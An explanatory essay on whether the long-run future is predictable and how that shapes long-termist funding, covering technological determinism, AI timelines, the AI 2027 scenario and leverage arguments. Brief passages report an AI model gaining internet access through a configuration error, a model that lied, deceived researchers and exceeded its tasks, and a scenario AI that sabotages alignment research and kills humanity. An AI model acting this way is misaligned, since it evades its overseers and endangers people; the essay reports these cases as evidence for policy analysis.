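# Narrow or Wide Futures: How Predictable the Long Run Is and What That Means for Funding

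## What it means for the future to be narrow or wide

Some philosophers, charities and governments try to improve the future over centuries or longer. Whatever they do, they have to assume something about how the future can go. The narrow view is that one or a few courses of events have most of the probability. The wide view is that many very different courses each have a real chance. Most people hold a view somewhere in between, and many have never asked themselves which way they lean.

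Whether a foundation expects a narrow or a wide future affects what it funds. Suppose two foundations agree on ethics and care equally about people alive now and people born in a thousand years. The first expects one danger, an engineered pandemic, to determine how the next few centuries go, so it funds vaccines and disease monitoring. The second expects hundreds of possible turning points and sees no way to pick out the important ones, so it funds schools, basic science and better government.

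In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) consider a similar case. They start from the ethical view that all welfare counts equally whenever it occurs, and list five priorities that someone who holds it might defend: preventing extinction, preventing the permanent loss of advanced civilisation, hastening good technology, hastening the settlement of space, and improving lives in the near term. Which priority comes first depends on facts about the future. Preventing extinction comes first if extinction is the only thing that could change humanity's long-term course. Near-term welfare comes first if that course will be the same whatever anyone does today, or if nobody understands the effects of present decisions well enough to act on them.

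### Trajectories

A trajectory is the course civilisation takes over a long period, including where it ends up. Nick Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, suggests picturing it as a collection of graphs, each plotting something important, such as wealth, happiness, or the state of science, against time. He concedes in a footnote that "the" trajectory may mislead if many futures are possible. The exact phrase would be "probability distribution over possible trajectories", which he finds too cumbersome to repeat. People who disagree about whether the future is narrow or wide are disagreeing about this distribution.

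The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, replaces the collection of graphs with a single curve, v(t), the value of humanity at time t. If humanity lasts τ years, the total value of its future is the area under the curve:

V = ∫ v(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = τ

This equals the curve's average height times its duration. An action that changes the trajectory is worth the area between the old curve and the new one.

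How wide the future looks depends partly on what is plotted. Two civilisations with different religions, governments and machines could have the same value curve, so they would appear as two futures on a plot of institutions but as one on a plot of value.

### Path, date and outcome

Three aspects of the future can be narrow or wide, and one can be narrow while another is wide. The path is the order and detail of events along the way. The date is when a key event happens. The outcome is the state things finally settle into.

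Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone, describe a future with a wide path but a narrow outcome. In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, they explain that their extinction story is not a prediction. Each choice in it may seem plausible, but a few together make the whole story improbable. Ten successive guesses, each 70% likely to be right, have less than a 3% chance of all being right. Yudkowsky and Soares think the ending is easier to predict than the route because many routes lead to it. That claim needs its own support, because having many possible routes is equally compatible with having many different endings.

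A future can be narrow in its outcome but wide in its date. Beckstead gives the example of the light bulb, which another inventor would eventually have produced without Thomas Edison. Forecasts of transformative AI often follow this pattern. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation dramatically, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress, and estimates of when it will arrive are called timelines. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay published by Forethought, Ord gives a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, he kept the median and added that he could not rule out arrival within nine months. His interval implies only about a 10% chance that the wait exceeds a century, so he is fairly confident that transformative AI will arrive but very unsure when.

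Elections are the opposite case, since everyone knows the date but the result may be hard to predict. The drafting of the US Constitution is a more important example. Once delegates had gathered in Philadelphia in 1787, an observer could see that their decisions might matter for a long time. But as Beckstead points out, the document could easily have been different, and the observer would have struggled to say in advance which clauses to push for.

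Asking whether the future is predictable is therefore too coarse for a funder, because different projects depend on different aspects of the future. A research project that must finish before transformative AI arrives depends on when it arrives. A campaign built around today's politicians depends on the path. A plan to shape the values of the final civilisation can work only if more than one outcome is possible.

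### Ignorance and openness

A person can be unsure about something that is already settled. The trillionth decimal digit of pi is fixed, but someone who has never looked it up should give each of the ten digits a one-in-ten chance. That spread of probability comes from the person's ignorance. A wide spread over futures might also come from ignorance, or it might reflect a world in which several futures really can follow from the present.

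The narrow view is different from determinism, the doctrine that any state of the world is compatible with only one state at a given later time. Jeroen Bouterse (2016) uses diagrams to show the difference in *Nature and history*, a thesis on how to write the history of science. In these diagrams, time runs from left to right, each line is a possible history, and the vertical distance between two lines shows how unlike they are at that moment.

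Two of the diagrams show deterministic worlds, in which no line forks. In one, lines that start close together spread apart, and in the other, lines that start apart converge. Two others show indeterministic worlds, in which a single line splits and its branches may either spread further apart or converge again. Bouterse argues that when people ask whether the present was bound to happen, they want to know whether the lines converge, which is a separate question from whether any line forks.

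Convergence is the tendency of different starting points to lead to the same outcome. Contingency is the degree to which an outcome depended on particular events and could easily have been different.

Even a deterministic world can be unpredictable in the long run. Suppose we start with a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole part, and repeat. The rule involves no chance, but any error in the starting number doubles at every step, so an error of one part in a billion grows to the size of the whole range after about 30 steps. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about ten steps. A marble released inside a bowl also obeys deterministic laws, but its final position is easy to predict because it comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts.

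Chance events can produce very predictable totals. Nobody can reliably predict a single toss of a fair coin, but in 10,000 tosses the number of heads will fall between 4,900 and 5,100 about 95% of the time. Similarly, a historian could believe that chance determines what happens to individuals and still expect population or trade to follow a steady course.

Bouterse argues that even if the world is deterministic, and only one of those lines is real, we can still say that history could have gone differently, because historical descriptions are always incomplete. "Someone tried to assassinate Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914" fits many exact arrangements of the world, including some in which he lived. Those arrangements may lead to very different twentieth centuries, or nearly all of them may lead to the First World War. The same reasoning applies to the future, since any description of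 the present leaves out almost everything.

Bouterse acknowledges a drawback of this answer. It depends heavily on what counts as historically possible and what counts as significantly different. Two people who agree about every causal fact may still disagree about how wide history is, because one describes it in finer detail.

The effects of a funder's small intervention tend to fade where histories converge and can become enormous where they diverge. But the sensitivity that makes these effects enormous also makes it hard to know whether they will be good.

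### Expected value and deep uncertainty

People can compare projects despite uncertainty about the future, usually by calculating each project's expected value, which is the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. Beckstead's central thesis is that what matters most is doing what is best *in expectation* for the long-run trajectory. He argues that even an action that makes the future one millionth better in expectation is far from negligible.

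Suppose only three futures are possible. In future A the decisive event is an engineered pandemic, in future B it is a long war between great powers, and in future C it is a new weapon that small groups can build. The first foundation assigns probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% to A, B and C, and the second assigns one third to each. The benefits in the table are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Project | Future A | Future B | Future C | Expected value, first foundation | Expected value, second foundation |
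|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic vaccines | 90 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 30 |
| Emergency food reserve | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Faster economic growth | 60 | 60 | −60 | 54 | 20 |

The foundations agree on every benefit in the table. They differ only in the probabilities they assign, so one ranks vaccines first and the other ranks the food reserve first.

The method needs probabilities, and sometimes people have good ones. A casino knows the odds on its roulette wheel, and an insurer with a million customers knows roughly how many houses will burn down next year. These are cases of ordinary risk. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot determine or agree on the right model or the probabilities.

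Deep uncertainty is different from a wide future. A lottery with a million tickets has a million possible winners but no deep uncertainty. A question with two possible answers can be deeply uncertain if some informed people give one answer a 5% chance, others give it 95%, and they share no method for resolving the disagreement.

Forecasts of AI show how the two can mix. Forethought reproduces the 2023 estimates of three forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, for the year in which AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but each gave a broad distribution, and the distributions overlapped a good deal. Ord suggests that blending all three would be a reasonable approach. Anyone who accepts a particular blend can calculate in the ordinary way, using a wide distribution. People who cannot agree on how much weight each forecaster deserves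 still face deep uncertainty, and some of them use decision rules that don't require agreed probabilities.

### Targeted, broad and robust work

Beckstead also supplied the usual terms for sorting projects, "broad" and "targeted". He starts from ripple effects. Curing a child's blindness helps the child, but it also frees the parents' time and adds a more productive worker to the economy, and each of those changes affects other people in turn. A broad intervention relies on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. A targeted intervention aims at a more specific effect on the far future, or at a relatively narrow class of ripple effects. Improving education for talented young people is very broad, stopping an asteroid is very targeted, and teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls in between.

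He has also drawn the distinction in other ways. Beckstead (2013), in *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, contrasts work on specific pivotal challenges with work that strengthens humanity's capacity to meet many possible challenges. 80,000 Hours' *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017) contains another version, in which targeted changes matter greatly in a narrow range of scenarios and general changes are useful in a broad range of them. The thesis sorts projects by how they produce their effects, while the 2017 wording sorts them by the number of futures in which they help, so the two can classify the same project differently.

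Later writers in effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources, refined the first test. The EA Forum wiki entry *Broad vs. narrow interventions* distinguishes the number of causal steps between an action and its goal from the number of causal paths. Some writers use "direct" and "indirect" for few and many steps, and keep "narrow" and "broad" for few and many paths. "Targeted" is a safer word than "narrow" for few paths, since a person with a narrow view of the future need not favour interventions of this kind. Handing out bed nets saves lives by essentially one path with three steps: someone distributes the net, someone hangs it, and it keeps mosquitoes off. Promoting peace could lower the risk of human extinction by many paths, each with many steps.

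Counting the steps in a plan and the separate paths to its goal helps show where the plan is fragile. A plan that needs four steps in a row, each with a 70% chance of success, works about 24% of the time. With five such plans, the chance that at least one works is roughly 75%, provided their failures are independent. In practice, a single bad assumption may cause several to fail at once. Extra paths also don't always add chances of success, because some may lead to harm.

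That last point is why broad and robust are different properties. A robust strategy does acceptably well across many possible futures. Faster economic growth is a broad intervention, since it acts through health, education, science, trade and much else. In the table it is not robust, because in future C it helps bring the dangerous weapon sooner. If that one entry changed from −60 to 60, growth would become the second foundation's best option by a clear margin, even though it would act through the same number of causal paths.

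By contrast, the food reserve works by one short path, feeding people when harvests or transport fail, and it helps in all three futures. Beckstead similarly finds reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) attractive partly because it can succeed even if we know very little about the far future. Diverting an asteroid is about as targeted as an intervention can be, but its value doesn't depend on any forecast of the next million years beyond the judgement that they are worth having.

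### The positions in dispute

- Technological determinists hold that the course of technology is largely fixed, so that people can alter its timing more easily than its direction.
- Some planners pick the date at which they expect transformative AI and fit their work to it.
- Others, Ord among them, want a mix of work that takes account of early, middling and late arrival.
- One group of writers on the long-run future expects it to end in one of two ways, very well or very badly.
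- Their opponents expect many possible end states, including a large number of middling ones.
- Advocates of robust strategies hold that when people cannot agree on probabilities, they should look for actions that do acceptably well in most futures.
- Philosophers who press the problem of cluelessness argue that we may have no sufficient reason to think an action's total long-run effects are good rather than bad.

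## The view that the course of technology is already fixed

Technological determinists think the range of possible future inventions is narrow. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), three founders of the company Mechanize, defend a strong form of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides now, because physics limits what can work and economic incentives push people to build whatever works best. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

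They apply this to AI and work. Many people would prefer AI tools that help workers to AI agents that replace them. Barnett and colleagues think companies will inevitably build the agents because they will be more useful. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, while a thousand autonomous robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. In their view, the only real choice left is whether to hasten full automation or wait for someone else to start it. They favour hastening it because they expect it to bring great wealth and new medical cures.

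All three have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Mechanize's stated aim is to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. That is a good reason to check the evidence, though it doesn't make it wrong. Luke Drago, one of their main critics, also has a stake. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve one person and are meant to keep people economically useful. Drago's *Technocalvinism* names the Mechanize view after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before they are born.

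Drago thinks Barnett and colleagues undermine their argument by recruiting, since nobody needs to work for something inevitable. This is one of his weaker objections. They say the outcome is certain but admit the date is not, so they can consistently hire people to bring the date forward.

### Inventions made more than once

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines in March and April 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones.

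Barnett and colleagues use these cases to argue that inventions appear soon after they become possible. They quote Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, who called independent multiple discovery "in principle the dominant pattern" and thought that discoveries made only once were the ones needing explanation. Merton's claim is hard to test because rivals stop looking for a discovery once someone publishes it, so many near-duplicates leave no record.

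If many people are close to the same invention, removing one of them delays it only slightly. Suppose ten teams work independently, each would take 20 years on average, and success is equally likely at any moment. The average wait for the first success is 20/10, or 2 years. If a funder persuades one team to quit, the average wait rises to 20/9, or about 2.2 years, a delay of less than three months. With only two teams, losing one would double the average wait from 10 years to 20.

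Hall and Héroult independently invented the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, but they had learned the same chemistry and could use the same kind of electrical equipment. Their simultaneous invention suggests that the process was bound to appear soon given the science and industry of the 1880s, though it doesn't show that this science and industry were themselves bound to appear.

Societies that developed separately provide a better test. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both nevertheless had irrigated farming, street grids around central plazas, currency, monarchs, hereditary nobles and tax collectors. They infer that the problems societies face often have only one efficient solution.

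Drago replies with examples of inventions that some societies had and others lacked. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Drago doubts the usual explanation, that they had no suitable draught animals, because people can push carts and wheelbarrows themselves. The Incas had llamas but used them to carry cargo on their backs, not to pull carts. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the state.

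A determinist can answer that the wheel and the state reached all these places in the end. Drago objects that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, because "not yet" can explain any absence. An invention's spread to a place also doesn't show that people there would have developed it themselves. The Spanish brought carts to Mexico, so nobody will ever know whether the Aztecs would have started using them on their own.

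The list of similarities is also weak evidence because Barnett and colleagues chose it already knowing what the two societies had in common. A fairer test would fix a list of technologies in advance and count how many each society had. The result would still depend on how specific the list was, since both societies had states and armies but only one had ships that could cross an ocean.

### When restraint works

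People have sometimes declined to use a technology. Barnett and colleagues propose that such restraint is easy if a substitute does the job about as well for about the same price, and that it fails if the technology offers a large, quick advantage that nothing else can provide.

| Technology | What happened | How Barnett and colleagues explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Heavy regulation held back its growth in the United States | Coal, oil, gas and hydropower can replace it |
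| Nuclear weapons | Many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread | No conventional weapon comes close in power |
| Strong encryption | The US government classed it as a munition in the 1990s, but its controls collapsed within five years | The software spread worldwide over the internet |
| Human cloning | Nobody has developed it | Any advantage would take decades or centuries to appear |

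Nuclear weapons support the rule only in part. States built them, but only nine have them today, and many others that could build them have chosen not to. South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. The world's stockpile has fallen by more than 80% since its Cold War peak, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. International restraint did not prevent the invention, but it has partly limited how many countries have the weapons and what they do with them.

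Human cloning is the hardest case for Barnett and colleagues, who concede that it looks like a counterexample. They reply that it has been feasible for only about one generation, which is too short a time to prove much. That is reasonable, since cloned scientists would have to grow up before anyone benefited from their work. But many people who want to restrain AI would be glad to delay it by a generation.

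Drago complains that the theory narrows over the course of the essay, from the claim that technologies in general emerge almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist to the claim that only those with an overwhelming advantage are sure to arrive. He adds that it is too easy to infer whether a technology's advantage was decisive from whether people developed it early. Barnett and colleagues could meet this objection by rating technologies' advantages in advance and waiting to see which ones people give up. Full automation would presumably get a very high rating, so the narrower theory would still cover the case they care about most.

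The supply of substitutes can also change. For a long time renewable energy couldn't compete with fossil fuels. Governments subsidised it, manufacturers cut costs as they produced more, and it now competes on price. Drago wants AI that helps people work to develop in the same way. He proposes models that represent individual users, small models that people can run on their own hardware, and powerful tools for single fields, like the protein-structure program AlphaFold. He thinks this work is urgent because people who lose their incomes to automation will no longer be able to buy such tools.

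Drago's comparison with energy is imperfect because a solar panel and a coal plant deliver the same electricity, whereas a tool that needs a human operator may never match an agent that works without one. He admits he can't guarantee that his plan would work.

The Mechanize argument also assumes that rivals will stay as bad at cooperating as they are now. In their account, restraint fails because any country that abstains falls behind. If countries could check that their rivals were abstaining too, that pressure would ease, and civilisation as a whole could choose between technologies in a way that no single country can. But the necessary institutions may take longer to build than the technology. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the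 world still lacks the technical and political tools to slow down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) defends a more cautious idea that he calls the technological completion conjecture. According to this conjecture, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases. A technology counts as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

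He reasons that neglecting a technology only delays the capabilities it would bring. If nobody funds the direct route to a capability, people may still reach it indirectly, or general progress may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Reading the first human genome took an international project more than a decade, but a single laboratory can now read one in days. A country that ignored genetics throughout the 1990s could buy sequencing machines today.

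Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited effort. Or people might never develop a technology that they could develop, even though research in general continued, for example because of a permanent and effective worldwide ban. The conjecture also does not apply if research stops, for instance because humanity goes extinct.

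Bostrom makes a much weaker claim than Barnett and colleagues. He allows that in a rerun of history the Industrial Revolution might have come at a different time or been replaced by a slow trickle of inventions. He compares the long run to a journey in which it may be hard to say where a traveller will be after one hour but easy to say that she will have arrived after five. He also does not think that having a capability means using it.

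His reasoning even counts against a fixed order of inventions. Neglected technologies arrive later than they otherwise would have, while favoured ones arrive on time or early, so the order changes even if the same technologies are eventually invented.

### Order, date, control and use

The order of some inventions is fixed. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. But inventions that don't depend on each other can come in either order. For example, two independent chains of five inventions, where each invention needs the one before it in its chain, can be interleaved in 252 ways. If all ten inventions formed a single chain, only one order would be possible.

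Barnett and colleagues would say that incentives determine which of the 252 happens, since people build the most profitable things first. People often do, but governments and donors also fund things that markets neglect. Drago gives the example of the race to the Moon, in which the United States developed technology that he thinks might otherwise not have existed for decades. Barnett and colleagues also concede that regulation can delay a technology. Delaying one technology by twenty years while others continue changes the order in which they are developed.

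The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal. Drago sees no reason why tools for attacking computer systems must come before tools for defending them. Differential technological development is the usual term for deliberately speeding up some technologies relative to others, typically protective ones relative to dangerous ones.

It is less clear how far anyone can move the date of a major invention. Drago argues that a few decisions brought general AI decades closer, including the donations that founded OpenAI and Google's publication of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He points out that experts' forecasts of the time left until general AI have shortened sharply since 2020. But forecasts can also shorten because people discover that a technology was always nearer than they thought. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to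 train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If they are right, better funding could have saved only about two years, unless it had also made the chips available sooner.

Even when an outcome is inevitable, who ends up with power and how many people are harmed can remain undecided. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, uses the British Empire as an example. Britain was eventually going to lose America, India, Canada and Australia. America broke away quickly, Canada and Australia gained power slowly and peacefully, and India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. Similarly, a fully automated economy might belong to one company, a few governments or most of the population.

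People can also use the same technology in very different ways. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but it changed Europe far more, partly because European alphabets needed far fewer characters. Some countries have used nuclear physics to build power stations, some to build bombs, and some to build both. So even if it is largely fixed which technologies people will develop, the future could still turn out much better or worse depending on how they use them.

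### The pauses of 2026

Several AI companies held back in the second half of 2026, which provides some new evidence about restraint. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company strengthened its defences during the pause and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

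OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays reports that the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks during internal tests. Less than two months later, OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

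Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, without an incident prompting the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the delay on 30 November. Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment, which means making the model's behaviour match its developers' intentions. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

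UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller research projects continue during the pause, and that Amodei promised to extend it if security hasn't improved enough by January. The pause was still in effect in early December.

Anthropic's delay is also hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic released two updated models on 9 November. But in an October filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this sceptical account accepts that the company probably postponed something.

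These episodes show that close competition doesn't force every company to go at full speed all the time. That doesn't refute Barnett and colleagues, who already accept that people can delay a technology. The episodes can't show that companies would give up a valuable technology for good, or even for several years. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived so soon after the cancelled model that a determinist could count that episode as support for determinism. Stronger evidence against determinism would be a decade in which every capable developer declined to build something plainly profitable.

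Amodei doesn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough. He wants federal legislation, because only a law would make every company comply. He and Barnett agree that competition pushes companies forward, but Amodei thinks a government can change the incentives.

Barnett and colleagues also assume that if one developer holds back, others will do the work instead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions this for China, the case most often cited. It estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer for models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate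 it.

These estimates concern a slowdown that hasn't happened. But if they are roughly right, the earlier calculation with ten independent teams understates how much effect restraint can have in AI, because slowing a leader also slows the followers who learn from it.

### Disagreements about history

More evidence about AI may not settle the argument. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) compare writers who expect AI to transform society with writers who doubt it. They conclude that the two camps disagree much more about history and how technology changes than about AI itself. Fisher and Severini focus on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and what path technological progress takes in the long run. Studying today's AI models won't answer any of these questions conclusively.

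The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but believes that a successor always takes over and improves faster, so progress as a whole stays exponential. A sceptic can agree with him about every past computer chip and still doubt that another successor will come. Fisher and Severini call people who think the transformation inevitable "strong transformationalists" and people who think it merely likely "weak" ones. They put Bostrom in the weak group. Barnett and colleagues, who wrote later, would belong in the strong one.

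People were this confident about the course of technology before computers existed. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling and concluded that technological change as a whole was accelerating in the same way. By 1909 he was predicting that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Fisher and Severini closely read prominent writers, a method that can identify the assumptions an argument needs but can't measure how much those assumptions influenced anyone's beliefs. Their most practical point is that believing a technology is inevitable can help bring it about. A company that thinks powerful AI is coming regardless has a strong reason to build it first, and its rivals then hurry as well. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* makes this complaint about Anthropic, which races to the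 frontier partly to set a good example there and so encourages others to race. If powerful AI arrives this way, its arrival won't prove that it was inevitable.

### What a funder can still change

A funder who accepts the Mechanize view should expect that campaigns to prevent a very useful technology forever will at best delay it. Persuading one of many independent developers to stop delays it very little, while a rule that binds all of them might delay it by years.

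Whether automation is inevitable and whether it is worth delaying are separate questions. Barnett and colleagues want to speed it up because they expect its benefits to far outweigh its harms. Someone could agree that automation is inevitable but expect a hurried transition to go badly, and so fund efforts to slow it down. Death is inevitable too, and people spend a great deal to postpone it. *Water Above the Ocean* does not go as far as recommending delay. It warns that speeding up leaves society less time to adapt and prepare, but accepts that slower progress would mean more deaths. It grants that the extra risk may be worth taking, but says Barnett and colleagues should argue for that properly.

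Changing the order of inventions may achieve more than delaying all of them. Suppose a dangerous technology causes 10 units of harm a year until a defence exists, and the defence arrives ten years after the technology. The total harm is 100. Bringing the defence forward by four years reduces the total to 60. Delaying the technology by four years has the same effect if work on the defence continues. Delaying both by four years leaves the total at 100, although the harm starts later.

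The same research often helps both attackers and defenders. While OpenAI was testing its defences in September, its AI agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI reported it, and Brotli's developers released a corrected version. Whether such work favours defence depends on who finds a flaw first and what they do next.

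Preparing for a technology looks more worthwhile the more certain the technology is. A scheme to retrain workers replaced by AI is wasted if AI never replaces any. If replacement is certain, the main risk is that the scheme will be ready too late, or so early that its methods are out of date by the time workers need them.

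## Planning for one expected date or for a wide range of dates

Most preparations for transformative AI, such as retraining schemes, have to be ready at about the right time, so even someone who is certain that the technology is coming must decide which dates to prepare for. Some planners choose one early date and fit their work to it, while others want work that suits many possible arrival dates.

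### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known story of early arrival is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander released in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI improves at programming through 2026 and begins to speed up AI research. In early 2027, when the AI is close to automating all of the company's programming, China steals its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Over the rest of that year, each model helps build a better one, until OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

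Staff then find signs that the AI is sabotaging research into its own alignment. An employee resigns and leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. The story has two endings from this point. In one, the race continues, robots build more robots during 2028, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to safer methods, and ends up with an AI that does what people want. The authors thought the first ending more likely.

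In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland explains why they wrote a story instead of an abstract argument. Critics can point to the exact step they doubt, people who accept the story can use it to decide which work is most urgent, and far more people will read a story to the end.

The five people who wrote the story also tried to write a good ending that didn't rely on solving alignment within two or three months, but after a long search they couldn't find one with believable international politics. This matters to planners because, if alignment needs years of extra time, somebody has to find a diplomatic way to get it.

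All this detail makes the exact story very unlikely. For example, the authors had to give their AI particular goals, and Lifland remembers putting the chance of those goals at perhaps 10% or 20%. But choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't solve the problem. Lifland imagines a startling event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. It probably won't happen in a given month, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about two in three. A story that always took the most likely next step would leave the event out and be too calm.

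### Why the authors chose 2027

Kokotajlo led the project, and the story was meant to express his view. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027 when the team began drafting in January 2024. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The team defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

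The team kept the date partly because moving everything to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. Lifland told AXRP that they all also considered 2027 one of the most likely single years, or close to it.

A year can be the most likely date for an event even if the event will probably happen later. Suppose a project will finish in 2027 if nothing goes wrong, but each of five independent mishaps has a 15% chance of delaying it by a year. The chance of no mishap is 0.85⁵, or 44%, and the chance of exactly one is 39%, so the most likely finishing year is 2027 but the median is 2028. Forecasts of AI have the same lopsided shape, because many things can delay progress and there is a limit to how early the work can finish.

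Few newspaper readers think about modes and medians. Several outlets treated 2027 as a confident prediction. When the authors published a new model, these outlets reported that the authors had postponed the end of humanity. Ord expects more such coverage once 2027 has passed, and worries that the public will dismiss everyone who warned about AI. A date of 2029 or 2030 would have kept the story credible for longer. The case for 2027 is that people deserve a warning about a grave danger that could come much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't come that soon.

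### The leverage argument

A planner can focus on AI arriving early without thinking it likely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued for this in a comment on *Broad Timelines*, which Ord posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026. Greenblatt accepts Ord's main point that people should give some probability to a wide range of dates, but he wants most people, or at least most of the talent, to work on the case where AI arrives early. He thinks they have more leverage there, meaning that the same amount of work improves the outcome more if AI arrives early than if it arrives late.

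Greenblatt gives several reasons. Few people are working on the problem now, so each additional person matters more. If AI arrives soon, the world will still be much like today's, so planners can target companies, officials and technical methods they already know. He also thinks early arrival is more dangerous, and that most kinds of work achieve more when the danger is greater. He expects people to reason better about concrete, near-term events than about distant ones.

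He also argues that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes early. For example, a method for monitoring today's AI models might still help in 2040, but a scholarship for schoolchildren would not help with a crisis in 2028.

The argument depends on transfer as well as leverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early project is worth 10 units if AI arrives early and 5 if it arrives late, while a late project is worth 10 if AI arrives late and 2 if it arrives early. With a 25% chance of early arrival, their expected values are 6.25 and 8, so the late project wins. If leverage makes anything achieved in the early case count double, the values become 8.75 and 8.5, and the early project wins narrowly. But without transfer, the early project would be worth nothing in the late case, and its expected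 value would drop to 5, well below 8.5.

Even without extra leverage, the early project in this example is the better choice whenever the chance of early arrival exceeds 38%. Greenblatt gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance that it will do so within five. Someone with those odds would need much less extra leverage than Ord to favor the early project.

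Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) had questioned this kind of argument two months before Ord's essay appeared. It points out that preventing an AI takeover is only as valuable as the future that follows. If the world avoids a takeover but a handful of people seize power instead, prevention has achieved much less. The benefit is therefore a product:

benefit = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without a takeover

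The note's two authors each estimated the second factor for three dates at which AI might fully automate AI research. To get each estimate, they multiplied together the probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and having those people reflect and bargain well.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | First author's estimate | Second author's estimate |
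|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

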